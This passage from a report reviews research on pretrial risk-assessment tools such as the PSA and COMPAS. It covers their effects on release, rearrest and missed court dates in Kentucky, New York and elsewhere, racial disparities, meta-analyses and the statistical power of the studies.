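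Even so, the jail population barely changed. The programme saved 223,000 hours of detention a year, equivalent to about 25 fewer people in jail on an average day across all 99 counties. Most eligible defendants were already getting out within a day. The 13.7-point gain also applied to only a fifth of cases, so it was about 3 points across all cases. The list of eligible charges excluded far more people than the score did, since 75% of cases had a low enough score but only 34% had eligible charges. The programme is therefore better evidence for binding rules than for risk scores.

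Missed court dates increased. Eligible defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed date. Albright estimates that 12% of the people who no longer had to pay bail and would otherwise have come to court missed a date. Among those who would not otherwise have been rearrested, 4.6% were rearrested, or about one new rearrest for every ten people who avoided a longer stay. The rise in rearrests is statistically significant under some methods but not others.

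Ouss and Stevenson found no such increase in missed court dates in Philadelphia, but detention there had not changed. In Kentucky, some of the people now missing court would otherwise have been in jail, and others would no longer lose money by missing it. Albright's estimates combine these two effects.

### Why judges resist or drift back

Pressure from voters is one explanation researchers have tested for judges' behaviour. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. This supports the idea that judges care about blame, and suggests that public scrutiny pushes them towards harsh recommendations more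 than towards accuracy.

Judges' caution around elections and after shocking cases doesn't explain why Kentucky's gains faded over several years. Both would lower release rates only temporarily, because the election effect ends after the vote and the reaction to shocking cases disappeared by about the fourth shift.

Another tested explanation is that judges have aims that the tool was not designed to serve. The evidence comes from sentencing in Virginia, a later stage at which judges may lawfully consider more than risk, so it is only a parallel to bail. Virginia's judges responded to the risk tool by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, according to Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper. But *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable fall in incarceration or improvement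 in public safety.

Judges systematically departed from the recommendations. In a simulation, following them strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people, so judges must have been more lenient with young defendants than the tool advised. Bail judges may face the same conflict, because the PSA also adds points for youth. A judge may agree with the PSA's prediction but override the score because they think a 20-year-old has more to lose from a week in jail.

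Other explanations are still conjecture, at least for bail. Dasha Pruss studied judges' resistance to a tool for predicting reoffending, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study emphasises the role of the organisations judges work in. That fits the suggestion that Kentucky's judges lost interest as training and attention from court administrators faded, but nobody has tested this explanation there. Many campaigners distrust the tools. Pilar Weiss of the Community Justice Exchange, an advocacy group, told The Intercept that they were "flawed, racist, classist tools". The Kentucky studies didn't examine whether judges override scores for that reason.

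Judges may also reject release recommendations because they have too few alternatives to jail. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city often ordered treatment or supervision, which a judge can do only where those services exist. Researchers have not measured whether offering these services leads judges to follow release advice more often.

### The case for letting judges override

A sample report from the mid-Atlantic city shows why a court might not want judges to follow the tool automatically. The defendant was charged with endangering the welfare of children. The formula scored him 4 out of 6 for new arrest and 5 for missing court, and recommended releasing him if he reported to pretrial services in person. The pretrial officer recommended overriding the formula, noting that the defendant posed a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, showed signs of dangerous mental illness,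 and was already on release for similar charges. Officers recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always because they thought the formula's recommendation was too lenient.

Some of this information could go into a better formula, as Angelova and colleagues suggest, but facts like these will always turn up in individual cases. They also suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they release, and teaching them to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail. These ideas are reasonable and follow from what the better judges did, but the study didn't test whether other judges would improve if they learned to do the same.

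If judges always followed the recommendation, the effects would also differ greatly by place. Kentucky would release far more people, Dane County would use more cash bail, and the mid-Atlantic city would have less misconduct with a jail population of about the same size.

A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would have trouble identifying them. Judges' records in the first half of the cases helped predict their records in the second half, but Angelova and colleagues warn that the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify reliably who does better than the formula. The better judges were no more experienced than the others, so seniority wouldn't help either.

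## Effects on racial disparities

Even if a risk score treats Black and white defendants alike, the racial gap in release can widen if judges override recommendations for release more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

### Accuracy, scores and release

People who argue about whether a risk score is racially biased are often answering different questions:

- Does the same score mean the same chance of misconduct for Black and white defendants?
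- Does the tool give one group higher scores than the other?
- Does adopting the tool change the gap between the groups' release rates?

Suppose a tool rates 40 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants as high risk, and the rest as low risk. If the court released everyone, police would rearrest 10% of the low-risk people and 30% of the high-risk people in both groups. The tool is equally accurate for both groups in the sense that each label corresponds to the same rearrest rate. But if judges release all low-risk defendants and detain all high-risk defendants, they release 60% of Black defendants and 80% of white defendants.

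The gap is now 20 percentage points, but whether it has grown or shrunk depends on what judges did before. The table shows three imaginary counties that adopt this tool.

| County | Black defendants released before | White defendants released before | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 30 | 20 |
| B | 55% | 75% | 20 | 20 |
| C | 70% | 75% | 5 | 20 |

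Judges can also change the racial gap by overriding the tool. If judges in county B kept ten of the 60 low-risk Black defendants in jail but followed the tool for everyone else, the gap there would widen to 30 points.

The Arnold foundation's claim that the PSA was "racially neutral" in Kentucky concerns only the tool's accuracy. In *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Porter, Redcross and Miratrix (2020) argue that researchers also need to measure what happens to release for each group, as well as bias in the tool.

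### Why false positive rates differ

A false positive is a person the tool labels high risk who would not be rearrested. In the example, 82 of the 100 Black defendants would not be rearrested, and the tool labels 28 of them (34%) high risk. Among white defendants, 86 would not be rearrested, and the tool labels 14 of them (16%) high risk. The false positive rate is about twice as high for Black defendants, although the label is equally accurate for both groups.

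This follows from simple arithmetic. For any group,

false positive rate = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*) ÷ *a* × *c*

where *r* is the share of the group whom police would rearrest, *a* is the share of high-risk people whom police would rearrest, and *c* is the share of all those rearrests that the tool catches with its high-risk label. If *a* and *c* are the same for two groups, the group with the higher rearrest rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the label is never wrong. A designer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by letting the label mean different things for the two groups or by catching a smaller share of the rearrests in one of them.

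ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) started the public argument about racial bias in risk assessments. Its reporters obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants higher risk. *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), a Center for Court Innovation report, describes the same pattern in New York City data, where a risk assessment was similarly accurate across racial groups but wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often.

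Critics focus on the false positive rate, because Black defendants who would have caused no trouble are more likely to be wrongly labeled high risk. Defenders reply that judges need the same score to mean the same risk for every defendant. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) add that several later studies found flaws in ProPublica's analysis, and that studies of other tools do not consistently repeat its results. More data can't settle which kind of equality matters. False positives do the most harm where a high score leads to jail, and much less where it leads to a reminder about a court date.

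*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) used COMPAS data to test whether Black and white defendants in the same risk group reoffended at different rates, and detected no difference over short follow-up periods. These periods are more relevant to bail because most pretrial cases end within months. The paper suggests that housing, employment and social support may affect reoffending over time in ways the scores don't measure.

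### Arrest records as evidence

All of these comparisons treat a new arrest as if it were a new offence. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods would commit an offence before trial, but police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily. They arrest ten of the 20 there and five of the 20 in the other. A tool that rates defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky will look accurate when researchers check it against arrests, although defendants from both offend at the same rate.

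Policing also affects the inputs, because people in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood will have longer records, and so more points, for the same past behaviour. The PSA counts earlier convictions rather than earlier arrests, which excludes cases that prosecutors dropped, but a conviction usually starts with an arrest. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite research showing that errors in only 4% to 7% of arrest data can make COMPAS significantly biased against Black defendants. Scores for missed court dates are less affected, because the court records those itself.

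Desmarais and colleagues accept that official records contain bias, but argue that judges without a tool read the same records, and nobody can see how much weight they give to each item. They recommend checking tools against convictions, filed charges and self-reported offending as well as arrests. Of these, only self-reports are independent of police decisions, and defendants have good reasons not to admit to new offences.

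### Kentucky judges and the "moderate" label

Stevenson found that Kentucky's racial gap in release widened statewide but not within regions. This did not establish whether judges treated defendants with the same risk label differently by race. Alex Albright tested this in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), using the first bail decisions before and after the 2011 law.

The gap between Black and white defendants in these decisions grew after the law. One reason was that judges in counties with a larger white population responded more to the new default. Stevenson's regional figures, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), show that release rates diverged across the state. Outside rural areas, the overall rate fell from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016. Black Kentuckians live mostly in cities, so a fall there widens the statewide gap.

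Albright also compared decisions by the same judges, which removes differences between counties. Judges overrode the default for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. The Intercept reported that judges in effect treated "moderate" as close to low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, this gap was visible only after the law.

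Higher scores among Black defendants within the moderate range, which ran from 6 to 13 points, are unlikely to explain the result. In an earlier version of the paper on recommendations, Albright found that judges were about equally lenient across that range, and that the advice widened the racial gap among defendants with identical scores. Police accounts of the arrests might have differed by race in ways the data don't record, but judges also heard those accounts before 2011, when the gap among moderate-risk defendants was not apparent.

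Albright's later slides repeat the finding, but the abstract of the April 2025 version of the paper no longer mentions race. The finding is therefore less settled than the paper's main result, that recommendations change decisions. The wider gap was also in whether judges required money, not in whether defendants left jail. Most of the people who gained free release under the 2011 law could already pay to get out, so some of the wider gap probably reflects Black families paying more often rather than more Black defendants staying in jail.

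Two experiments suggest that risk scores can affect decisions differently depending on the defendant's race. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, 246 people who work in pretrial courts decided invented cases that varied the defendant's race and risk level. According to Policy Research Associates, a research firm, the way the researchers presented the score made no difference, but decisions matched the score less consistently when the defendant was Black. Because the cases were invented, unrecorded facts can't explain this difference, but the decisions also had no real consequences. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes a laboratory study in which algorithmic advice lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants but affected high-risk defendants unequally by race.

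### Mississippi and Virginia

*Employing Standardized Risk Assessment in Pretrial Release Decisions* (Marlowe, Ho and colleagues, 2020) followed 521 defendants in a Mississippi court that was trying to base release on a risk assessment instead of mainly on bond. Staff assessed the defendants within two weeks of arrest. The defendants spent about 60 days in jail on average, compared with the 90 and 180 days that were typical in the same counties.

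The assessment predicted rearrest equally well for Black and white defendants, and the two groups had similar scores. But Black defendants spent an average of 61 days in jail and white defendants 46, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Also, 11% of Black defendants were offered a diversion programme, compared with 23% of white defendants.

Marlowe and colleagues had no matched group of defendants without an assessment, and they say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. The 60-day average may be shorter than the usual stays partly because the court took different kinds of cases. The study also does not report the racial gap under the old bond practices, so the 15-day difference could be smaller or larger than the earlier gap. It does show that defendants with the same score were not treated equally.

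Hochstedler Webb and colleagues tried to estimate the errors made by the VPRAI and by judges in Prince William County, Virginia. Their data did not record whether defendants missed court or were arrested again, so they treated the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as imperfect signs of whether the person would have done either. They then estimated the error rates that best fitted the data. The table gives percentages for 987 Black and 1,003 white defendants.

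| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| VPRAI recommended detention | 19.1 | 7.0 |
| Court detained | 59.5 | 45.0 |
| Estimated: VPRAI recommended detention, among people who would miss court or reoffend | 86.0 | 49.3 |
| Estimated: court detained, among people who would do neither | 51.4 | 39.7 |

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues conclude that both the tool and the judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct, and that the disparity was larger for judges. Their model allowed the true risk to depend on missed court dates, employment, drug history and earlier violent arrests, but not on race directly. If Black and white defendants differed in risk for any other reason, the difference would appear in the results as an error by the tool or the judge.

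The model also implies that nearly everyone the tool recommended detaining would have missed court or reoffended, which is hard to believe. Even in Kentucky's highest PSA categories, only 30% of released defendants missed court and 23% had a new arrest. The model's estimates of misconduct depended partly on the recommendations it was used to evaluate, because there were no records of what defendants did.

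The top two rows of the table are counts and don't depend on the model. If the court had followed the VPRAI exactly, the gap in detention rates would have been 12 percentage points, slightly less than the actual 14.5. But Black defendants would have been 2.7 times as likely as white defendants to be detained, instead of 1.3 times, because the court would have detained so few people in either group. A reform can therefore narrow the gap in percentage points while increasing the ratio, and people on opposite sides may cite whichever measure supports their position.

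### New York City: equal advice, unequal decisions

The release assessment that New York City introduced in late 2019 makes nearly equal recommendations across racial groups. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 87% of Black defendants, 88% of Hispanic defendants and 85% of white defendants. These shares are similar partly because the cut-off is so lenient that differences in scores have little effect on the recommendation.

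Judges' decisions were much less equal. The table covers people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release on recognizance. Figures are percentages of each group.

| Judge's decision | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 26 | 32 | 43 |
| Bail | 44 | 39 | 29 |

Goh and colleagues then adjusted for other differences between the groups, including criminal history and housing. This reduced the Black-white gap in release on recognizance from 17 percentage points to 9, and the gap in bail from 15 to 6. They attribute the part of each gap that the adjustment removed to judges giving too much weight to old convictions, missed court dates and unstable housing. The tool had already counted those facts when it rated the defendants likely to return to court.

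The remaining 9 points could come from race itself or from facts the researchers did not have. Since 2022, New York law has also required judges to consider whether the alleged offence involved serious harm and whether the defendant has a history of using or possessing firearms. The tool includes neither factor. Goh and colleagues also can't tell whether judges looked at the assessment. Their figures show that judges' decisions differed by race even when the tool's advice was the same, but they don't show whether the tool widened or narrowed the gap.

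### The Pretrial Justice Institute withdraws its support

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce pretrial detention, encouraged courts for years to adopt risk scores, arguing that they could lower jail populations, reduce racial disparities and keep communities safer. It withdrew that support in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (February 2020), writing "We made a mistake". Its main reasons were that the tools deepen inequity by relying on data that reflect structural racism, and that racial disparities persisted after reforms, both in places that released many more people and in the many that did not.

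The institute, which already opposed using scores to decide whom to detain, now also opposed using them to set conditions such as electronic monitoring or curfews. It recommended issuing more citations, holding full detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, and helping people with needs such as transport and treatment.

The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (November 2020) argues that the tools cannot accurately predict flight or violent crime, and that they label people "risky" even when their odds of success are high.

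Desmarais, Monahan and Austin first answered in an open letter, which 19 other researchers endorsed, including Evan Lowder, who led the Indiana study. They argue there and in their article that tools predict new arrests, including violent ones, much better than chance, and that tools should be compared with judges deciding without them. To show that a tool worsens disparities, a study must find a larger racial gap in decisions made with the tool than in those made without it. They wrote that the evidence that tools worsen disparities "simply is not there".

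That was too strong, because Albright's 2019 study had compared decisions before and after Kentucky's default and found a wider racial gap among moderate-risk defendants afterward. But they were right that the institute's own evidence did not meet this test, because disparities that persist after a court adopts a tool do not show that the tool widened them.

Despite their dispute, both sides want fewer people in jail, and Desmarais and colleagues endorse the institute's proposals on detention hearings and support for defendants. They also agree that most released people cause no trouble. The institute concludes that "high risk" is a misleading label, while Desmarais and colleagues think defence lawyers can use the same figures to argue for release.

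Desmarais and colleagues and the institute disagree mainly about what judges would do without a score. Most state laws and bail schedules would still direct judges to consider charges and criminal records, and Desmarais and colleagues expect judges to use these with more bias when they have no score. The institute wants courts to rely less on predictions of any kind. Its case is therefore stronger where a legislature is willing to limit detention by law than where dropping the score would return the decision to judges.

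### What happened to the gap in release

In most places where researchers could compare release with and without a risk score, the racial gap changed little. The gap did not change within Kentucky's regions, detention fell by about the same number of percentage points for both groups in Mecklenburg County, and the Black share of New Jersey's jail population was the same in 2018 as in 2012. The Indiana and Dane County studies found no significant difference by race in the score's effects. None of these places used the race-specific cut-offs that produced the simulated gains in New York.

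Black defendants can also benefit less than white defendants from bail reforms that don't use a risk score. Since 2017, Massachusetts judges have had to consider what a defendant can afford when setting bail. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that pretrial detention then fell by 40% for white people and by 3.1% for Black people. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Understanding Racial Disparities in the Massachusetts Pretrial System*, the study behind those figures, also found that the number of Hispanic people in pretrial detention rose between 2017 and 2024. These changes were measured over time without a comparison group, so other causes may have contributed.

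Courts could considerably narrow the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants without releasing riskier people. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate how often defendants of each race would engage in misconduct if the court released everyone. It found that about two-thirds of the gap came from judges treating Black and white defendants differently when they had the same potential for misconduct. Differences in risk explained the other third.

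## Pooled reviews, and how study design changes the answer

The studies of Kentucky, Travis County, Indiana, Mecklenburg and New Jersey found different effects. Researchers often combine such studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their results so that chance in any single study matters less. The average for risk assessments is favourable, but it depends heavily on weak studies and on programmes for juveniles.

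### The 2019 meta-analysis

Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements*, searched 13 databases for studies that compared people who had a risk assessment with people who did not. They found 22, covering 1,444,499 people. Fourteen concerned pretrial detention, and the others sentencing or release from custody. Thirteen covered juveniles.

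The results are odds ratios, meaning the odds of detention with a tool divided by the odds without one. The odds are the share of people detained divided by the share not detained. A ratio below 1 means less detention with the tool. The pooled odds ratio was 0.63 for all kinds of custody and 0.52 for pretrial detention.

If a court without a tool detains 30% of defendants, the odds of detention are 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.52 gives 0.22, or a detention rate of about 18%. Viljoen and colleagues describe the effect as making detention about half as likely, but in this example it is about three-fifths as likely, because an odds ratio differs from a ratio of probabilities when an outcome is common. The fall of 12 percentage points would still be far larger than the 3 or 4 points in Travis County and Kentucky.

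Viljoen and colleagues rated 13 of the 22 studies as having a serious risk of bias. Many of these compared a place before and after it adopted a tool, without accounting for differences between the two groups of people or for other reforms made at the same time. Excluding the 13 studies moved the odds ratio for all custody only from 0.63 to 0.70, but its confidence interval then ran from 0.44 to 1.10, so it was no longer statistically significant. This analysis is weak evidence about bail either way because 12 of its 16 results concerned sentencing and only three concerned pretrial detention. Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence that tools reduce custody as low.

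The pretrial figure of 0.52 combines eight results. Four came from juvenile systems, and detention fell in all four, in one case from 67% to 40%. But in each of them the authorities were also offering alternatives to detention. The other four came from adult courts:

- In Philadelphia, a randomised trial of bail guidelines with 1,800 defendants found no change in detention overall, although judges became more likely to release low-risk defendants.
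- In Washington, DC, the share of defendants released without restrictions rose from 1% to 12%, but the share released at all did not change.
- In Kentucky, release rose by 4 points and then fell back.
- In Lucas County, Ohio, the share detained rose from 17% to 23%.

None of the four adult studies found a lasting fall in detention. The average may look so favourable partly because Viljoen and colleagues classed the Washington study as showing less restrictive decisions. If they had used its figures for unrestricted release, its odds ratio would be about 0.07, which would lower the average a lot.

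The total of 1.4 million people also makes the evidence sound broader than it is. Stevenson's Kentucky records account for 71% of them.

Ten of the 22 studies measured new offences or violations such as missed court dates. The pooled odds ratio for any new offence was 0.85, but it rose to 0.90 and was no longer significant when the weakest studies were excluded. For violations it was 1.03, or no change. Viljoen and colleagues conclude that places which reduced custody did not see more reoffending. This offers little reassurance about adults awaiting trial, because missed court dates rose in Kentucky, and the Kentucky result is one of only three pretrial results left after the weakest studies are excluded.

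### Newer reviews

*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviewed 21 articles on whether tools widen racial gaps in legal decisions. Ten found no effect on the gap, eight found that it narrowed or would have narrowed if officials had followed the tool, and three found harsher treatment of one group, which in one article was white probationers. Five of the six articles on the PSA found no significant widening.

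Lawson and colleagues did not calculate an average, because the studies measured different outcomes in different settings. Six of the 21 articles looked only at decisions made after a court had adopted a tool, so they could not show whether the gap had changed. Only six articles received a strong quality rating. The three unfavourable results do not include Albright's 2019 finding that Kentucky judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants. Funding for the review came through a grant led by Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan, who have argued publicly for keeping the tools.

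One of the favourable articles, a 2020 study by Sloan, examined the Ohio tool that Travis County uses. Before the county adopted it, non-white and Hispanic defendants were 40% more likely than white defendants to be detained before trial, and the gap narrowed afterwards. This is more encouraging than the equal declines in Mecklenburg, but the narrowing may not last if the effect on detention lasts only two months.

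In *Man and machine*, Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, a common fear among lawyers, and the evidence they cite suggests that the tools' influence shrinks over time. Their review mainly covers research published between 2010 and 2025, so it does not include the Utah trial, in which release without cash bail rose by 5.3 points.

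### The favourable case, and the courts that had no data

Desmarais and colleagues make the strongest case for the tools. They cite the 2019 meta-analysis and the Indiana study as evidence that the tools reduce detention. Where releases did not rise, as in Kentucky, they blame judges who would not release people regardless of their scores, and point out that judges would have released more defendants if they had followed the tool.

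This is a fair reading of Kentucky, but it doesn't apply everywhere. In Dane County, following the recommendations more closely would have meant more cash bail. The meta-analysis is also weaker support than they suggest, because it gave the evidence a low rating and relied on juvenile programmes. Their claim that release rises when judges really use the results rests on the Indiana study, where judges may have followed the guidelines mainly in cases they found easy.

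Desmarais and colleagues recommend the tools as one part of a larger reform that also includes a presumption of release, an end to money bail and more services for defendants. That approach is more defensible than adopting a score alone, but it makes the score's own effect harder to test.

Most courts haven't tried to measure the effects of these tools. Movement Alliance Project, an advocacy group critical of the tools, asked 52 jurisdictions what had happened to their jail populations. Nine reported a fall, and about eight others had an answer but did not report a fall. The remaining two-thirds either didn't track the number or couldn't say what effect the tool had had. No jurisdiction could give the group concrete data on the racial make-up of its jail.

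The nine positive answers are no better as evidence than the before-and-after averages from Lucas County, and the group's counterexamples have the same flaw. Its graph of Kentucky shows the pretrial jail rate rising from about 75 per 100,000 adults in 1970 to about 315 in 2015, although the state had used some kind of score since 1976. Over those 45 years, changes in policing, drug laws and sentencing could easily have outweighed any effect of a score. The survey does show that many courts adopted a tool to reduce jailing and then did not check whether it worked.

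### Similar tools, different studies

Differences in the tools' accuracy are unlikely to explain why the results vary so much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose predictive accuracy scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The studies differ much more in what they compared and counted.

| Study | Starting point | Design | Outcome | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
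| Goldkamp and Gottfredson, Philadelphia, 1980s | No guidelines | Randomised trial | Detention | 90 days for new arrests | No overall change |
| Stevenson, Kentucky, 2011 | Optional score | Regression discontinuity in time | Release within three days | From the change to 2016 | Up 4 points, then lost |
| Stevenson, Kentucky, 2013 | Older score | Regression discontinuity in time | Release and misconduct | At the change | Almost no change |
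| Sloan and colleagues, Travis County, 2013 | No research-based score | Regression discontinuity in time | Non-financial release | About 90 days each side | Up about 4 points, gone after two months |
| Redcross and colleagues, Mecklenburg, 2014 | Older score | Interrupted time series | At least a day in jail | Six months after | Down 10 points, mostly before judges saw a score |
| Lowder and colleagues, Indiana, 2016 | No score | Matched groups | Non-financial release | One-year pilot | Up |
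| Redcross and colleagues, New Jersey, 2017 | Bail schedule | Interrupted time series | Ten days or more in jail | Seven months after | Down 8 points, with four other reforms |
| Griffin and colleagues, Dane County | No printout | Randomised trial | Days in jail, new arrests | Two years | No detectable change |
| Imai and colleagues, Utah | No printout | Randomised trial | Release without cash bail | First decision | Up 5 points |

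### What the court had before

Where a court already used a risk score, a result near zero means that the new score added little to the old one. In Kentucky, for example, the PSA replaced an earlier score in 2013, so a result near zero there does not mean that the earlier score had no effect.

Comparisons between using a risk score and using none are getting harder to find. Close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used a pretrial tool by 2019, according to a survey cited in Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), so a court that adopts a tool now may well be replacing an older one.

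A tool's effect depends on a court's earlier practice as well as its earlier tools. Viljoen and colleagues describe a study of juvenile probation in which sites that had placed 46% or 47% of young people in custody placed 31% to 33% after adopting a tool, while a site that had placed 8% went up to 21%. Similarly, Utah's strict judges became more lenient, while Dane County's lenient commissioner did not. Some of this pattern may be chance, because a site with an unusually high or low rate in one year will tend to move back towards the average in the next. But a tool with fixed cut-offs should also push courts towards a common rate, increasing jailing in courts that began below that rate and reducing it in courts that began above it.

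### Release decisions, days in jail and jail populations

Whether Washington, DC, counts as a success depends on the outcome measured. The share of defendants released without restrictions rose twelvefold, but the share released at all did not change. A researcher studying the burden on defendants would report a large effect, while one studying jail beds would report none. Kentucky's results also depend on the measure, since non-financial release rose 13 points and release within three days rose 4 points.

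Supporters of the PSA have cited higher release rates in Lucas County, but Viljoen and colleagues list the county's study as the only pretrial one in which detention increased. Both could be true if, for example, more people were released without paying bail but fewer were released overall.

Comparing results in different units can be as misleading as comparing different outcomes. The published Travis County result is a 6.5% relative increase in non-financial release, and Kentucky's is an increase of 13 percentage points, which makes Kentucky's effect look twice as large. Kentucky's rate rose from 21% to 34%, a relative increase of 62%, which is nearly ten times Travis County's. In percentage points, Kentucky's increase was about three times as large.

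### Rearrests per defendant or per person released

Two researchers could describe the results in Kentucky differently. After the state's 2011 law, the share of defendants who left jail within three days rose from 63% to 67%, and the share rearrested rose from 7.3% to 8.0%.

- Per 100 defendants, rearrests rose from 7.3 to 8.0, an increase of about 10%.
- Per 100 people released, they rose from 7.3 ÷ 0.63 = 11.6 to 8.0 ÷ 0.67 = 11.9, an increase of about 3%.

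(The second calculation treats everyone who left after the third day as still in jail, which is a simplification.)

The rate per defendant better measures how many additional offences the public faced, while the rate per released person, which hardly changed, better indicates whether courts had begun releasing riskier people. An advocate for the law could therefore accurately quote 3% and an opponent 10%. The choice of rate matters less for missed court dates, which rose from 12.1 to 14.3 per 100 people released.

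Release rates also depend on how many people are booked, and reforms often change that number. Suppose police arrest and book 100 people, and 67 leave jail within three days. The next year police again arrest 100 people but give citations to 20 with minor charges, all of whom would have left quickly. Of the 80 people booked, 47 leave within three days. The release rate has dropped from 67% to 59%, although 33 people stay in jail longer than three days in both years. Kentucky's citation rule and New Jersey's greater use of summonses both push the release rate down in this way.

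### How long the researchers kept watching

If release rises by 4 points for two months and then returns to normal, as in Travis County, the average effect is 4 points over the first two months, 0.7 over the first year and 0.3 over the first two years. Studies covering the longer periods would probably report no effect. Kentucky's gains took years to fade, so a study that ended in 2012 would have reported a success.

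The length of time defendants are followed also varies widely between studies. Viljoen and colleagues list 60 days in one study and 90 in another, while half of the ten studies that measured misconduct did not report a length. Cutting the period short caused the truncation bias in the foundation's first Kentucky report, but a long period can hide a tool's effect. The Utah researchers counted arrests over two years. Many cases will have ended by then, and the bail decision no longer directly affects those defendants. Their later arrests occur in both groups and dilute any difference between them. For similar reasons, Desmarais and colleagues advise against counting crimes committed after a case has closed when testing how well a pretrial tool predicts.

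### How many people a study needs

Most people don't get arrested again before trial, so a small change in that rate is hard to tell from chance. A common rule gives the number of people each group needs:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *δ*²

Here *p* is the usual rate of the outcome and *δ* is the change the researchers want to detect. If the change is real, a study of this size has an 80% chance of finding it at the usual standard for statistical significance. The 16 comes from adding the values for that standard (1.96) and the 80% chance (0.84), squaring the sum to get about 7.8, and doubling the result because the study compares two groups.

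If a risk score cut rearrests by a tenth, from 8% (about Kentucky's rate) to 7.2%, *δ* would be 0.008 and each group would need 16 × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 0.008² = 18,400 people. About 0.55% of Kentucky's defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. To detect a fall of a tenth in that rate, each group would need about 289,000 people, roughly two years of the whole state's cases.

The table applies the rule to the two PSA trials. The last column is the smallest change that each could be expected to find.

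| Trial and outcome | Rate without the PSA | People per group | Needed for a 10% fall | Smallest detectable change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, first-year data: new arrest | 28% | about 945 | 4,100 | 5.8 |
| Dane County, first-year data: new violent arrest | 5.2% | about 945 | 29,200 | 2.9 |
| Utah: new arrest | 16% | about 4,900 | 8,400 | 2.1 |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the Dane County trial "reasonably powered" and take its null result to mean that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. Their reading holds for large effects. The New York simulation predicted that missed court dates would fall by up to 24.7%, which would have been about 7 percentage points in Dane County. The trial had enough people to detect a fall of that size and found none. But either trial could have failed to detect a 10% fall, which would still mean hundreds fewer missed dates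 a year in a large county.

Any "no change" in the reviews may mean that a study was too small to rule out chance. In Lake County, Illinois, the share of defendants arrested while awaiting trial rose from 4% to 8% after the county adopted a tool, and Viljoen and colleagues recorded this as no change. They don't give the number of defendants in their summary, but a doubling can be due to chance if the sample is small enough.

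Using more months of data doesn't always solve the problem. Travis County books about 2,400 people a month, and detecting a 10% change in its non-violent rearrests would take about 13,500 people before the switch and as many after it. That is nearly six months of bookings in each period, but the effect on release disappeared after two months. Kentucky has enough cases, but it didn't assign people at random, so the main danger is that something else changed too, which a larger sample can't fix. Pooling several randomized trials would reduce the role of chance without adding this danger, provided that they count the same kinds of arrests over the same length of follow-up.
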